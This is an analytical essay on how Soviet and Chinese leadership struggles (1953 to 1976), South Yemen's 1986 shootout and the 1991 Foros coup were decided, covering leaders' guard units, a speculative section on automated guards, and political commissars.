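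The plotters were still nervous about the Central Committee. When one speech went on too long, Aleksei Kosygin, soon to be premier, interrupted to warn that the committee's members might come and carry them all out, as in 1957. Khrushchev did not resist. On October 14 a plenum accepted without debate his "request" to retire because of age and ill health.

Foreign communists heard different explanations for Khrushchev's removal than the Soviet public did. The CIA (1964) considered a briefing for the Austrian party one of the most plausible lists of the charges against him. The list included the complaint that he had turned the dispute with China into a personal quarrel. The CIA found only slight hints of what had set off the removal. *Coup d´état in KGB style?* (Sniegon and Pivovarov, 2024) describes how Brezhnev then secured his own position, partly by limiting controls that Khrushchev had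 introduced. Like Zhukov, Semichastny did not keep his job for long, and Brezhnev replaced him in 1967.

| | June 1953 (target: Beria) | June 1957 (target: Khrushchev) | October 1964 (target: Khrushchev) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | Beria's, until army officers replaced them that night | The KGB's; its chairman backed Khrushchev | The KGB's; its chairman backed the plotters |
| Army | With the plotters, who brought tanks into Moscow | With Khrushchev, through Zhukov | Stayed out by agreement |
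| Votes | Probably a Presidium majority for demoting Beria; Central Committee told afterward | Presidium seven to four against Khrushchev; Central Committee for him | Presidium and Central Committee both against Khrushchev |
| Communications | Beria's ministry listened in on others, but the officers cut him off from it | Khrushchev's allies had telephones, KGB cars and military planes | The plotters, through the KGB |
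| Compromising information | Mostly Beria's, which united the others against him | Khrushchev's side had the terror archives | Of little importance; the charges concerned his conduct in office |
| Outcome | Beria arrested, later shot | Khrushchev stayed | Khrushchev retired |

### Was the Central Committee a real electorate?

Many scholars have treated the Central Committee as the body that really chose the Soviet leader. Robert Daniels described a "circular flow of power" in which the first secretary appoints regional party chiefs, they fill seats on the Central Committee, and the committee keeps him in office. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith's more general selectorate theory holds that a leader survives by rewarding enough of the people who have a say in choosing him. On either view, Khrushchev won in 1957 because he had more supporters among the people who chose the leader.

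Torigian thinks personal standing and compromising material count for more than policies or favours. He also argues that contenders fight mainly over which body gets to decide, and that the army and police can choose whose orders to obey.

The events of 1953 are very hard to reconcile with the idea that the Central Committee acted as an electorate. The Committee had no choice to make, and some members of the Presidium may not have had one either. The political scientist Brian Taylor argues that the officers who arrested Beria had every reason to regard their order as a legitimate one from the party and government. That may explain why they obeyed, but the Central Committee, which was supposed to settle such matters, had not voted on the arrest.

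The evidence from 1957 is mixed. Khrushchev had replaced 45 of the 84 regional and republic party chiefs directly under the Central Committee between March 1953 and February 1956, as the circular flow would require. But the committee also included ministers whom his industrial reforms would send out of Moscow, and one of his allies said his opponents had counted on their support. Mikoyan believed the plenum would have approved Khrushchev's removal if the Presidium had presented it as a decision already made. Serov remembered members who held back until they could see which side was winning.

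Brown nevertheless rejects the common view that the plenum was a ritual. She argues that Khrushchev's managers scheduled many of the people he was about to promote to speak late because the outcome was still unsettled. Khrushchev's son recalled his father worrying that ministers and retired officials in Moscow might defect. Her evidence is compatible with Mikoyan's. Central Committee members could be won over, but many wanted to know who was winning before they committed themselves, much like the officers in Singh's study of coups. Zhukov provided planes to bring them to Moscow and made clear in his speech which side the army was on.

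Khrushchev's removal in 1964 is the best evidence for the electorate view, although Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, presents it as a challenge to recent scholarship on authoritarian politics. He stresses that the plotters were trying to save their careers and had no new programme. But that motive is consistent with selectorate theory, which is about careers as much as programmes. Khrushchev had introduced compulsory turnover for party officials in 1961 and split most regional party committees in two in 1962, which lost him the support of the people who had helped to save him in 1957. Kosygin's outburst is also hard to explain if the Central Committee only approved decisions made elsewhere.

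Personal standing is the weakest part of Torigian's case. Molotov had more of it than anyone in 1957, yet he lost. A Soviet editor told President Kennedy that Khrushchev himself thought Molotov would have beaten him by 95 percent to 5 in a popular vote. Torigian answers that Zhukov's fame and the execution lists overcame Molotov's reputation. This is plausible for 1957, but it makes standing hard to measure before the outcome is known, and it does little to explain the rise of Brezhnev, whom nobody considered a revolutionary hero.

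His argument about force is much stronger. In each struggle, the winners had at least the consent, if not the support, of whoever could have stopped them by force. They still wanted their victories to look legitimate. When Zhukov offered to arrest the majority in 1957, Mikhail Suslov, one of Khrushchev's allies, asked what crime they could charge them with, and Khrushchev chose the plenum instead. The Central Committee's votes mattered once the Presidium had split and the committee's members had assembled. If Serov had sided with Bulganin that week, the delegation might never have got into the Kremlin.

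## How were Chinese leadership struggles decided between 1971 and 1976?

China's leaders knew how Khrushchev had won in 1957. Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, a decade of mass campaigns and purges that began in 1966, partly because he feared that a Chinese Khrushchev would take over the party. Two crises settled who would succeed him. In September 1971, his chosen heir, Marshal Lin Biao, died in a plane crash while apparently fleeing the country. In October 1976, four weeks after Mao's death, a few of his colleagues arrested his widow and three of her allies.

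### The fall of a named successor

Lin had been one of the party's best generals in the civil war and was defence minister from 1959. Mao made him his heir in 1966, and in 1969 the party named him as Mao's successor in its constitution.

The conflict between Mao and Lin began over the state presidency, an office with little power. Mao proposed abolishing it in March 1970, while Lin and his allies wanted to keep it and give it to Mao. Lin opened a Central Committee plenum that August at Lushan, a mountain resort, by praising Mao's genius. Chen Boda, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, and several of Lin's generals then accused Zhang Chunqiao, a leading radical, of belittling that genius. Mao sided with Zhang, purged Chen and made the generals criticize themselves. The party later called the dispute over the presidency an attempt by Lin to usurp power.

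Mao weakened Lin over the following year without dismissing him. In January 1971 he replaced the leaders of the Beijing Military Region, whose troops surround the capital. In August he took a train to southern China, where he criticized Lin to local commanders and officials ahead of a party meeting that was to decide Lin's future. Lin's family heard about this in early September at the seaside resort of Beidaihe, so they had about a week's warning.

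Lin's son, Lin Liguo, was a 25-year-old air force officer whose rank gave him far more influence than was usual at his age. In March 1971 he met a few friends in Shanghai, and one of them drafted the "Outline of Project 571", whose numbers sound like "armed uprising" in Chinese. Only two of its nine sections deal with military strategy. The plotters considered attacking Mao's train with flamethrowers, blowing up a bridge under it, or firing at it with an anti-aircraft gun aimed horizontally, but they admitted that their forces were not ready. Most of the outline denounces Mao, who in the plotters' view used one group to destroy another and then turned on the group he had used.

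According to the official account, Lin ordered Mao's assassination on September 8, but Mao changed his travel plans and reached Beijing safely on September 12. That evening Lin Liguo flew to Beidaihe in an air force jet. His sister, Lin Liheng, warned guards from Unit 8341, the regiment that protected the top leaders, that her mother and brother were about to take her father away, possibly against his will. The warning reached Premier Zhou Enlai, who ordered the jet to stay on the ground. Around midnight Lin, his wife and his son drove past a cordon of guards to the airfield. The jet took off without a co-pilot, navigator or radio operator and crashed in Mongolia about two hours later, killing all nine people on board. Nobody has satisfactorily explained why the guards let the car through despite the warning.

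### What the evidence supports

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Lin died in the crash | Soviet doctors exhumed the bodies, identified his skull and found signs of tuberculosis, which he had had | Firm |
| His son's circle planned to kill Mao | The outline itself and the testimony of Li Weixin, a plotter who survived | Probable |
| Lin gave the order on September 8 | A note that the government attributed to him, and confessions from prisoners | Weak |
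| Lin chose to flee to the Soviet Union | A bodyguard later said that Lin had asked how long the flight to Irkutsk would take; his daughter's warning suggests that others were taking him | Uncertain |
| The plane ran out of fuel | Chinese embassy staff estimated that half an hour's fuel was left; Soviet investigators thought it could have reached Irkutsk | Doubtful |

The outline became public because Mao had it circulated inside the party, even though it attacked him. According to The China Project's *Lin Biao flew too close to the sun*, the discovery of the notebook on a table at the air force academy was a little too convenient, but there is little reason to doubt that the notebook is genuine.

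Most historians outside China doubt that Lin himself was plotting. Jin Qiu and Yang Jisheng, who both wrote histories of the affair, conclude that he was not, and Qiu describes him as sick and passive. Her father was Lin's air force commander, which gave her unusual access to the people involved and perhaps a reason to sympathize with them. *The Tragedy of Lin Biao*, by Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun, also finds a plot by Lin very unlikely because, according to Five Books' *Books by Frederick Teiwes & Warren Sun*, it would have contradicted everything he had done earlier in the Cultural Revolution.

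That argument has limits, because Mao had not previously been about to purge Lin himself. The poor quality of the plan is better evidence that Lin did not devise it. A commander of his experience would hardly have relied on a few air force units and kept the ground armies he had once led in reserve. Most likely, his son's circle plotted incompetently and the family panicked when Mao returned to Beijing, but Lin may have given his approval at the last moment. Telephone records, minutes and diaries might have settled the question, but the Politburo approved their destruction in the late 1970s.

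The purge of the high command met no armed resistance. Mao and Zhou arrested the chief of the general staff and the heads of the air force, the navy and military logistics, and held them incommunicado. More than 1,000 senior officers lost their posts within a month. *Prestige, manipulation, and coercion* describes how Hua Guofeng, a provincial official whom Mao had just brought to Beijing, watched the operation closely and concluded that one had "to proceed in steps with a plan, to take the initiative."

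### A majority that avoided a vote

When Mao died on September 9, 1976, Hua Guofeng was premier and first vice-chairman of the party, which made him its highest-ranking member. Mao had chosen him only that spring. The other three members of the Politburo Standing Committee were Ye Jianying, an elderly marshal, and two radicals, Zhang Chunqiao and Wang Hongwen. Zhang and Wang belonged to the group Mao had called the "Gang of Four". Its other members were Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, and Yao Wenyuan, who oversaw propaganda. All four owed their rise to the Cultural Revolution.

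Hua began to organize against them within days. He visited Li Xiannian, a vice-premier, on the pretext of a hospital check-up, and Li took the message to Ye under cover of an outing to the botanical garden. Ye had served on the Politburo with Hua since 1973, but according to Teiwes (2024), in *Understanding Elite Politics Through Relentless Research*, he said he had not understood Hua's "political color" until the spring of 1976. If Ye had raised the matter first, he could not have been sure of Hua's support. Hua's approach removed that doubt and showed Ye that the acting head of the party was willing to take responsibility.

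Hua tested other colleagues with vaguer questions. On September 16 he asked several of them how to deal with the Gang of Four problem that Mao had raised. Ji Dengkui answered that the four should be treated differently from one another, and Hua left him out of the plan.

Ye at first wanted to wait a decent interval, then have an enlarged Politburo meeting criticize the Gang of Four, demote Zhang and send him out of Beijing, and leave Jiang Qing as a figurehead. The plotters would probably have won a Politburo vote, since they had at least six votes, and perhaps nine, against the Gang's four. But the losers could have appealed to the Central Committee. Ye and Chen Yun, a veteran party leader, went through its membership several times and decided they could not count on winning there.

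Late in September Li asked Wu De, the head of the Beijing party, whether he knew how Khrushchev had come to power. Wu recounted the events of June 1957. Like Molotov's group then, Hua's group had a majority in the top leadership but could not be sure of winning in the Central Committee. They therefore decided to arrest the Gang before anyone could call a plenum.

### The evening of October 6

Wang Dongxing, Mao's longtime chief bodyguard, controlled Unit 8341. He also ran the party's General Office, which handled the leaders' papers and called them to meetings, so he could both summon leaders to a meeting and supply the guards to arrest them there. His guards bureau planned the arrests, and Ye said to beat Wang Hongwen to death if he had a gun.

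Ye kept the army in reserve. He had already spoken to the heads of the army, navy and air force, and on October 5 he told General Yang Chengwu to stay by the telephone and keep control of the services. Hua won over the commander of the Beijing garrison. The plotters had planned to wait until about ten days after the October 1 National Day holiday, but Ye urged them to move faster, and on October 4 Hua set a two-day deadline.

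On the afternoon of October 6 the General Office called the Standing Committee to an evening meeting in Huairen Hall, inside Zhongnanhai, the walled compound in Beijing where the leaders live and work. The agenda covered the fifth volume of Mao's selected works and the site of his memorial hall. Neither Zhang nor Wang Hongwen could easily stay away from a discussion of Mao's legacy, and the book gave the plotters a good reason to invite Yao.

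Hua and Ye waited inside. Guards seized Wang Hongwen in a corridor, where he punched and kicked them, and brought him before Hua, who read out an order placing him in isolation for investigation. Zhang and Yao did not resist arrest. Another team arrested Jiang Qing at her residence in the compound, and others detained Mao's nephew, Mao Yuanxin, who had carried messages between Mao and the Politburo.

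At about ten o'clock Geng Biao, a senior party official, arrived at the central radio station with a warrant from Hua. Soldiers from the garrison helped take over the radio and television stations, and an officer from the Beijing Military Region led the occupation of the party newspaper, *People's Daily*. The remaining Politburo members in Beijing then met at Ye's house outside the city and made Hua chairman of the party and the Central Military Commission. The meeting ended after four in the morning, by which time the succession had taken about eight hours.

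Older accounts treat Ye as the main organizer of the arrests. *Prestige, manipulation, and coercion* gives Hua more of the credit, since he proposed them and outranked everyone else. Ye told Hua that the arrests would have been difficult without Hua's approval. *Keeping The Party Going* (Laflamme 2026) also gives Hua a pivotal role in the party's move from the Cultural Revolution to the economic reforms that followed. But Hua could not have managed alone. He offered Ye the party chairmanship just after the arrests, which suggests he knew how much he needed the old generals to accept the result. Wang Dongxing was just as necessary on the night, because only his guards were available to make the arrests inside the compound.

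### Why newspapers and militia did not help

The Gang of Four had substantial military power on paper. Zhang headed the army's General Political Department, which supervised its political officers, and was political commissar of both the Nanjing Military Region and the Shanghai garrison. But when he took over the department, he asked his daughter who would listen if he went there to speak. Wang Hongwen had served in the Korean War and afterwards played the clarinet in a military band. Senior officers saw the four as people who had contributed little to the revolution and then profited from the persecution of those who had won it.

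Ye, by contrast, had lost day-to-day control of the Central Military Commission in February 1976, when Mao gave it to another general on the grounds that Ye was "sick". Commanders still took Ye's calls because they had known him for decades. Formal office still mattered, as Hua's case shows, but it gave a leader power over troops only if their commanders accepted his right to give orders.

Control of the press let the Gang interpret Mao's wishes to the country, but it was useless once the four were in custody and soldiers had occupied the studios and the newspaper. Yao seems to have recognized this weakness months earlier, when he wrote in his diary, "I have no iron in my hand, just a pen." The new leaders also kept the arrests from the public for two weeks, so the Gang's supporters did not know what had happened or who was behind it.

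The Gang had built up a militia in Shanghai to balance the regular army. Wang Hongwen discussed street fighting with colleagues there and showed them American films about it, and the militia received weapons after Mao's death. The militia could not prevent the arrests because it was more than 1,000 kilometres from Beijing, where the four lived and worked among guards who answered to Wang Dongxing. At best, it could hold out long enough to make the party reconsider the arrests.

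Some Shanghai leaders wanted to resist. One proposed closing the port and holding out for as long as possible, in the spirit of the Paris Commune of 1871. Others planned to tell the country how Khrushchev had come to power. Meanwhile, Hua's side had called Ma Tianshui, a senior Shanghai leader, to Beijing and shown him the case against the Gang of Four. He found it unconvincing, but on October 13 he told his colleagues that the militia could not resist the military, and Shanghai gave in. His decision fits Singh's account of coups well, because he accepted the side he expected to win even though he still thought it was wrong.

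### Was it a decision of the party?

The party's own account describes the arrests as collective and lawful. Zhu (2021), in *Hua Guofeng Brought Crucial Stability After the Cultural Revolution*, repeats the party's claim that Hua, Ye and others acted "on behalf of the Politburo". This account has some basis, since Hua was the senior party officer, most of the Politburo probably agreed with him, and its remaining members in Beijing unanimously approved the new leadership that night.

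The Politburo voted only after the arrests, when four of its members were already locked up. A Central Committee plenum did not approve the purge until July 1977, nine months later. Under the party constitution of the time, the Central Committee chose the Politburo and its Standing Committee, and the plotters had deliberately avoided asking it. Chen Yun was reluctant to accept the use of force for this reason. Ye later called the arrests an exceptional method for an exceptional time and said that the party would never use it again. Jiang Qing raised the same issue when the guards came for her. She wrote to Hua, "I don't know whether this is a decision of the Central Committee."

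The charges were also weak. Wang Dongxing told the Politburo that the Gang had been preparing a coup, but later research, including work by Teiwes and Sun, has found that they were not. Hua's side may have believed the charge, since Hua was worried about contacts between Zhang's brother and a tank division near Beijing. They also claimed to be carrying out Mao's wishes. Mao had criticized the four, but he had said the problem was not a big one and could wait for a year or more. Ma complained that Hua's side had arrested the four before looking for evidence.

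*"Smashing the Gang of Four" Revisited* uses the plotters' memoirs to argue that Hua's faction usurped power by military force, while the Gang sought it through legitimate procedures. The claim about Hua's faction is convincing, but the paper is too generous to the Gang. According to official histories, Wang Hongwen set up his own duty office in Zhongnanhai two days after Mao's death and told the provinces to report to it. Even if the winners exaggerated that episode, the Gang's Shanghai allies were arming a militia because they expected a civil war. The Gang also had good reason to prefer a vote in the Central Committee, where it might have won.

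The arrests settled a succession struggle by the methods of a palace coup, but they were not strictly a coup, because Mao was dead and Hua already held the highest post in the party. A legal majority in the top leadership made those methods easier to defend.

Hua did not keep power. Mao had treated four men as his heir (Liu Shaoqi, Lin Biao, Wang Hongwen and Hua), and none of them led the party five years after Mao's death. Hua held the top posts in party, state and army but had played no major part in the revolution, whereas Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged for the last time in April 1976, had been one of its leading commanders. At an army celebration in August 1977, less than a month after Deng returned to work, the whole audience stood to applaud his portrait. According to Teiwes, Deng's quiet campaign to remove Hua began in late 1979.

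In February 1980 Wang Dongxing lost his post as vice-chairman of the party. That June, according to two people who spoke to Torigian for *Prestige, manipulation, and coercion*, Ye asked Hua whether they should do to Deng what they had done to the Gang of Four. Hua refused and gave up the party chairmanship the following year.

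## When do the leader's own guards decide the outcome?

Anyone who plans to remove a leader has to deal with the *leader protection unit*, the armed body that guards top leaders and controls physical access to them. Khrushchev's opponents in 1964 and Hua Guofeng in 1976 had the guards on their side, whereas Beria's captors in 1953 had to get around his guards.

The leader's guards decide who can see him and whether visitors can carry guns. They drive his car, so they know his movements in advance and can stop him from reaching his destination. They or a sister service run his telephones. They also watch the rooms through which visitors and papers reach him, which gives them some power over what he knows. In China, the same service also chooses the bodyguards for the leader's colleagues, and those bodyguards watch the colleagues constantly.

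### Who commands the guards

China's Central Guard Bureau protects the top leaders and the Zhongnanhai compound. Formally, it is the Ninth Bureau of the police ministry and also falls under the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission. But K-News' *Личность одного из высокопоставленных сотрудников службы безопасности Си Цзиньпина установлена* (2026), a Russian-language relay of a CNN report, describes it as independent of the ministry and answerable to Xi's office.

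The guard bureau's most important link is probably to the party's General Office. *The authority, functions and political intrigues of the General Office*, a chapter published by ANU Press, lists the guard bureau among the office's fourteen bureaus, along with bureaus for confidential communications and encryption. Cai Qi, the office's director since March 2023, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee. One official therefore oversees the leaders' meetings, encryption and bodyguards, much as Wang Dongxing did in 1976.

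Beijing has never announced who commands the bureau. Foreign specialists have long believed that it is Zhou Hongxu, a major general, and K-News reports that the White House confirmed this when it published the guest list for Xi's state dinner in September 2026. ABC News' *Who was invited to China state dinner* (2026) reproduces the list with Zhou only as a deputy director of the General Office. Sing Tao's *中央警衛局長周洪許兼任中辦副主任* (2026) relays a Singaporean report that the list also named him as head of the bureau. Zhou very likely runs the bureau, but only his General Office post appears in both versions of the list.

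It is also unclear when Zhou took over. Sing Tao's article puts it around 2021. But Zhou's predecessor, Wang Shaojun, died of an unspecified illness in 2023, and when state media disclosed the death three months later, they described Wang as the director at the time he died. Zhou may have run the bureau while Wang kept the title.

Chinascope's *Leadership* calls Zhou the first chief to come from outside the bureau. This fits Sing Tao's report that he commanded an artillery regiment and became deputy chief of staff of the Northern Theatre's ground forces. But K-News places him behind Xi at talks in Kathmandu in October 2019, so he was not a stranger to Xi. Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a party newspaper, speculated to CNN that Zhou's new visibility might point to a bigger role in the coming leadership reshuffle.

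The KGB's Ninth Directorate supplied the Soviet leaders' bodyguards and drivers, ran their country houses and guarded the Kremlin. Its head answered to the KGB chairman, as did the head of the separate directorate that ran the government's secure telephones. The general secretary had no guards outside this chain of command, so his safety depended heavily on whom he appointed as chairman.

North Korea divides the job of protecting its leader among several bodies. The Guard Command reportedly has its own heavy weapons. The party's Central Committee and the State Affairs Commission, the top state body, each have a guard department, and a separate army corps defends Pyongyang. All of them appear to answer to Kim Jong Un. Some estimates put the Guard Command at 100,000 troops or more, but these rest largely on defectors' accounts, and outsiders cannot check them.

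### Aden, January 13, 1986

Ali Nasser Muhammad was president of South Yemen, the only Marxist state in the Arab world, and led its ruling Yemeni Socialist Party. By the end of 1985 he was losing control of the party's Politburo to a group around Ali Antar, the vice-president, and Abdel Fattah Ismail, a former president who had returned from exile in Moscow.

The Politburo was due to meet on the morning of January 13. Ali Nasser's car stood outside as if he had arrived, but he had left for Abyan, his home province. According to survivors, one of his bodyguards carried a briefcase to the president's empty chair, took out a machine pistol and shot Ali Antar. The guards also killed the defence minister and the head of party discipline.

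But the president's rivals had brought their own bodyguards, who shot back, and Ismail and another Politburo member, Ali Salem al-Beidh, got out of the building. Ismail died soon afterward in disputed circumstances. Aden radio announced that the president had foiled a coup and executed the plotters, including Ismail. The announcement was an attempt at what Singh calls "making a fact", and it failed. Much of the army's armour sided with the president's rivals, while most of the navy and part of the air force backed him. The fighting lasted more than a week and killed thousands of people. Ali Nasser fled to North Yemen with tens of thousands of his supporters, and al-Beidh took over the party.

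More accurate shooting would probably not have saved the president, because many officers were loyal to their home districts and tribes, and the deaths of their patrons gave them a reason to fight.

### Foros and Moscow, August 1991

Gorbachev spent August 1991 at Foros, a seaside residence in Crimea. KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov, defence minister Dmitry Yazov and several other officials wanted to stop him from signing a treaty that would have transferred much of the central government's power to the Soviet republics. On August 18 they sent a delegation to Foros. It included Yuri Plekhanov, head of the KGB's Guard Service (the successor to the Ninth Directorate), whose authority got the visitors past the gate.

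Gorbachev found all his telephones dead because KGB technicians had just cut the lines. He refused to declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers. Plekhanov then sent Gorbachev's chief bodyguard back to Moscow and left his own deputy in charge, and armed men blocked the garage and the helicopter pad. About thirty bodyguards stayed and promised to defend Gorbachev, but they could not reconnect the telephones or drive him out. The family followed the news from the BBC on a small radio. Some of the plotters later claimed that Gorbachev could have left but preferred to wait and see who won. The blocked garage makes this hard to believe, but we don't know what he would have done if he had been able to leave.

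The plotters had no similar control over Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic. On the morning of August 19, Alpha, the KGB's elite assault unit, had men near his house outside Moscow. They received no order to arrest him, and he drove to the Russian parliament. By the following night, tens of thousands of people had gathered around it.

Alpha was supposed to storm the building with another KGB unit, paratroopers and interior ministry troops. Its officers inspected the area, expected a massacre and refused to go in. Other commanders stalled. Yazov withdrew the troops on August 21. Accounts differ on who refused first, and after the coup failed, every commander had a motive to claim that he was the first.

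### What guards need in order to win

A hypothetical example helps explain why Plekhanov's part of the plan worked and the assault did not. Suppose each person a plot depends on has an independent 5 percent chance of leaking it or refusing on the day. The chance that nobody does either is 60 percent (0.95^10) for a plot that depends on ten people and 13 percent (0.95^40) for one that depends on forty.

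Plotters need only a few people to capture one man in a villa, and only a few more to capture a committee in one room. Targets in separate places add another risk, because each arrest can fail. If four arrests each have an independent 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is only 66 percent.

A single chain of command also reduces the number of people whose consent matters. The guards at the gate in Foros only had to let their chief in, whether or not they believed in the coup. If a second service had guarded the same gate, Kryuchkov would have needed its chief's consent as well.

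Surprise lets plotters act before their target becomes harder to capture. On the morning of August 19, 1991, Yeltsin was in a country house, and a day and a half later he was in a large public building behind barricades.

Guards are few and lightly armed and can usually hold a building only for hours, so it matters whether a rival force is nearby. They decide the outcome if other commanders accept the result before a stronger force arrives.

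| | Target | Chain of command | Surprise | Rival force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aden, 1986 | A committee in one room | The president's guards | Yes | The rivals' bodyguards in the building; hostile army units nearby | Three leaders dead, others escaped, civil war |
| Foros, 1991 | One man in a residence | The KGB | Yes | About thirty loyal bodyguards, cut off | Gorbachev isolated for three days |
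| Russian parliament, 1991 | A large building and a crowd | The KGB, the army and the interior ministry | No | Armed defenders and some troops who had changed sides | No assault |

The plotters who held Gorbachev at Foros met the conditions almost perfectly, but their coup still failed because they did not also defeat Yeltsin. Winning over a leader's guards does not give plotters control of the state if someone else has the standing to give orders. Plotters in China would be less likely to face such a rival, because China has no elected provincial presidents. China's top leaders also work in one compound under one guard service, so a faction that controlled the service would be less likely than Ali Nasser's gunmen to meet bodyguards loyal to the intended victims.

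### What protection from the guards costs

North Korea applies counterbalancing to the leader's guards themselves. This puts more armed men who know his movements near him, and two units that distrust each other may open fire in a false alarm. An outer ring of guards can also trap the leader and his inner guards, as happened at Foros.

Rotating guard chiefs keeps them from building a personal following. Xi replaced the head of his guard bureau in 2015, more than two years after he took power, according to three unnamed sources in the South China Morning Post's *Is Xi Jinping protecting himself from an internal threat?* The outgoing general became a deputy commander of the Beijing Military Region, which may have kept him from becoming a resentful enemy. But a new chief has to learn the routines and get to know the men, and an outsider brings ties from wherever he served before.

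Xi may also be choosing outsiders for other security posts. In February 2026, Chinascope relayed a Taiwanese report that an officer of the People's Armed Police had taken over a key internal security command that had long been vacant. The previous holder had reputedly served under Zhang Youxia, the senior general who fell from power that January. Commentators suggested that Xi wanted to keep such posts away from Zhang's network in the army, but nobody has confirmed this motive.

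When guards report to more than one official, a second official has a chance to notice a strange order. But the guards may also receive contradictory instructions and do nothing when the leader needs them. Reporting lines that exist only on paper offer little protection, and two of the Central Guard Bureau's three lines seem to be of this kind. A leader may also inherit guards who report to someone loyal to a predecessor. The ANU Press chapter, citing interviews, reports that Wang Gang, who directed the General Office from 1999 to 2007, may have monitored Hu Jintao for Hu's predecessor, Jiang Zemin.

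### If machines stood guard

Parts of an automated guard already exist. China routinely uses face-recognition gates and large camera networks. In May 2024, during an exercise with Cambodia, the Chinese army showed a robot dog carrying a rifle and controlled by a soldier. The US Secret Service has used an unarmed robot dog to patrol Donald Trump's residence in Florida. South Korea has tested sentry guns that can pick out a target but wait for a person to authorize fire.

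There is still no public evidence that armed robots guard any head of government, or that a single system controls the doors, cameras and weapons of a leader's residence and decides by itself whom to admit and whom to shoot. China could already use either, since the equipment inside Zhongnanhai, its leadership compound, is secret.

Plotters could not bribe a machine guard or coerce it by threatening relatives. But it would also lack the scruples of Alpha's officers, and would carry out an order to confine the leader if the order had valid credentials.

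Whoever sets the permissions would then become the weak point. For a door, the permissions are a list of faces to admit. For a camera network, they determine who can see the pictures and who can delete them. For an armed robot, they determine whose orders it follows and whom it treats as an intruder. If three technicians could do what once took forty guards, and each carried the same 5 percent risk, a plot that depended on them would hold together 86 percent of the time instead of 13 percent. They could remove the premier from the list overnight, and in the morning he would have no human guard to appeal to. The technicians who cut the lines to Foros had a similar power, and Gorbachev's thirty loyal men could do nothing about it.

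The obvious safeguard is to require two officials to approve every change. If each has a 10 percent chance of being disloyal, and their loyalties are independent, the chance that both are disloyal is only 1 percent. But the chance that at least one is disloyal, and can therefore block a change the leader urgently needs, rises to 19 percent. If both officials owe their careers to the same patron, their loyalties are not independent, and the chance that both are disloyal would be higher than 1 percent.

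The leader could instead keep the final permission for himself, but his captors would then have a reason to force his hand onto the scanner. He could watch his own perimeter without asking the guard chief what was happening outside, and a separate satellite link would make him harder to isolate than Gorbachev was.

Automated guards would be less useful against rival forces. A few robots in the Politburo's meeting room in Aden might have killed everyone on the president's list, but they could not have stopped the tanks. In Moscow, machines would have gone into the parliament if somebody had sent them, but Kryuchkov and Yazov, who could have insisted on the assault, both hesitated.

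## Do political commissars prevent factional capture of the army or help it?

The leader's guards protect a few buildings, whereas the People's Liberation Army has about two million members, most of them far from Beijing. The party relies on its political commissars to stop anyone from turning these troops against the leadership. But the commissars also handle promotions and personnel files, which would be very useful for *factional capture*, in which one group within the elite takes over an institution and uses it against the others.

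### One order and one promotion

The Bolsheviks introduced commissars during the Russian civil war, when they depended on units that had changed sides and might do so again. Soviet advisers brought the idea to China in the 1920s. As Li explains in *The People's Liberation Army as a Party Army* (2022), the Chinese Red Army had the same problem after 1927, because many of its men came from Nationalist and warlord armies. At the Gutian conference in December 1929, Mao established the party's absolute leadership over the army. According to Brookings' *Thoughts on the political demise of Miao Hua*, he imposed the commissars over the objections of more professionally minded officers. He later summarized the rule in the slogan that the party commands the gun.

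Today every unit from the regiment up has a commander and a commissar of equal grade, and battalions and companies have junior political officers. A party standing committee of five or six people decides all major questions in the larger units, from operations to supplies. The commissar is usually its secretary and the commander his deputy, according to Lim (2026), in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*

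Suppose a Chinese army brigade receives an order to move two battalions to a training ground near a provincial capital. According to a US Army paper, T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), the brigade's staff drafts a plan, the party committee reviews it, the commissar approves it for the party, and the commander gives final approval. The commander then runs the march, while the commissar explains its purpose to the troops and monitors the commander. Each reports to his own counterpart at the next level up.

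A commander who wanted to send the battalions into the city would need the commissar to join him, or at least to keep quiet. Or he could declare an emergency, because the regulations let a commander act alone in a crisis and report to the committee afterwards.

A brigade commander who hopes to become a general needs a recommendation from his military superior and the agreement of the commissar and party committee at that level. Political officers also keep his file. The Political Work Department of the Central Military Commission manages promotions, and one of the commission's vice-chairmen oversees its personnel work. Xi Jinping signs the final order. The Strategist's *With the promotion of new generals, Xi prioritises internal control* describes a ceremony in July 2026 at which a vice-chairman read the order out in Xi's presence. Xi can refuse any name, but he can't know most of the candidates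 personally, so he depends on the people who draw up the list and write the files.

Li sees serious flaws in the common view that the commissars' separate reporting line lets the party watch the army from outside, because commissars report to no civilian party body at any level. The army recruits, pays and promotes them. A commissar who reports his commander's failures therefore damages the record of a unit he helps to lead, and Li finds that commissars are more likely to cover failures up. It is also unclear how much a commissar's report can harm a commander. Lim writes that commissars assess the commander's performance for the commander's superior, whereas T2COM says they report only on loyalty and obedience to party policy.

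### Rivals, partners or accomplices

Western scholars of the Soviet army disagreed about whether commissars and commanders had opposing interests. Roman Kolkowicz, in *The Soviet Military and the Communist Party* (1967), described a lasting conflict in which officers wanted professional independence and the party used commissars to deny it to them. William Odom, a US Army officer and Soviet specialist, replied in the 1970s that senior officers were party members who shared the outlook and interests of civilian officials, and that disputes were between bureaucratic groups, with soldiers and civilians on both sides. Timothy Colton, in *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority* (1979), found that when officers took part in politics, they mostly kept to military questions, on which the party tended to satisfy them. He also found that political officers usually helped their commanders instead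 of policing them.

If Kolkowicz was right, a faction trying to capture the army would face a commissar who opposed it in every headquarters. If Odom was right, a split in the party leadership would leave each faction with both commanders and commissars. Colton's findings suggest that a commissar will probably not report a commander whose success helps the commissar's own career.

Kolkowicz's view fits the fall of Marshal Zhukov in 1957, since one of the charges against him was weakening the political officers. China's army today looks more like the one Odom and Colton described. Lim cites a 2021 study that found five past air force commissars had held senior commands before taking the post, and three went on to command the air force. Li reports that Xi's anti-corruption drive caught as many political officers as military, logistics and armament officers, so commissars do not appear to be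 more loyal or honest than other officers.

Commissars do seem to prevent coups. Casey (2020), in *The Durability of Client Regimes*, studied all the dictatorships that a great power sponsored between 1946 and 2010. Soviet sponsorship reduced a regime's risk of collapse, but sponsorship by the United States, Britain or France had no association with survival. Casey argues that this is because Moscow imposed effective methods of coup prevention on its clients, while Western governments left their clients' armies largely unchanged.

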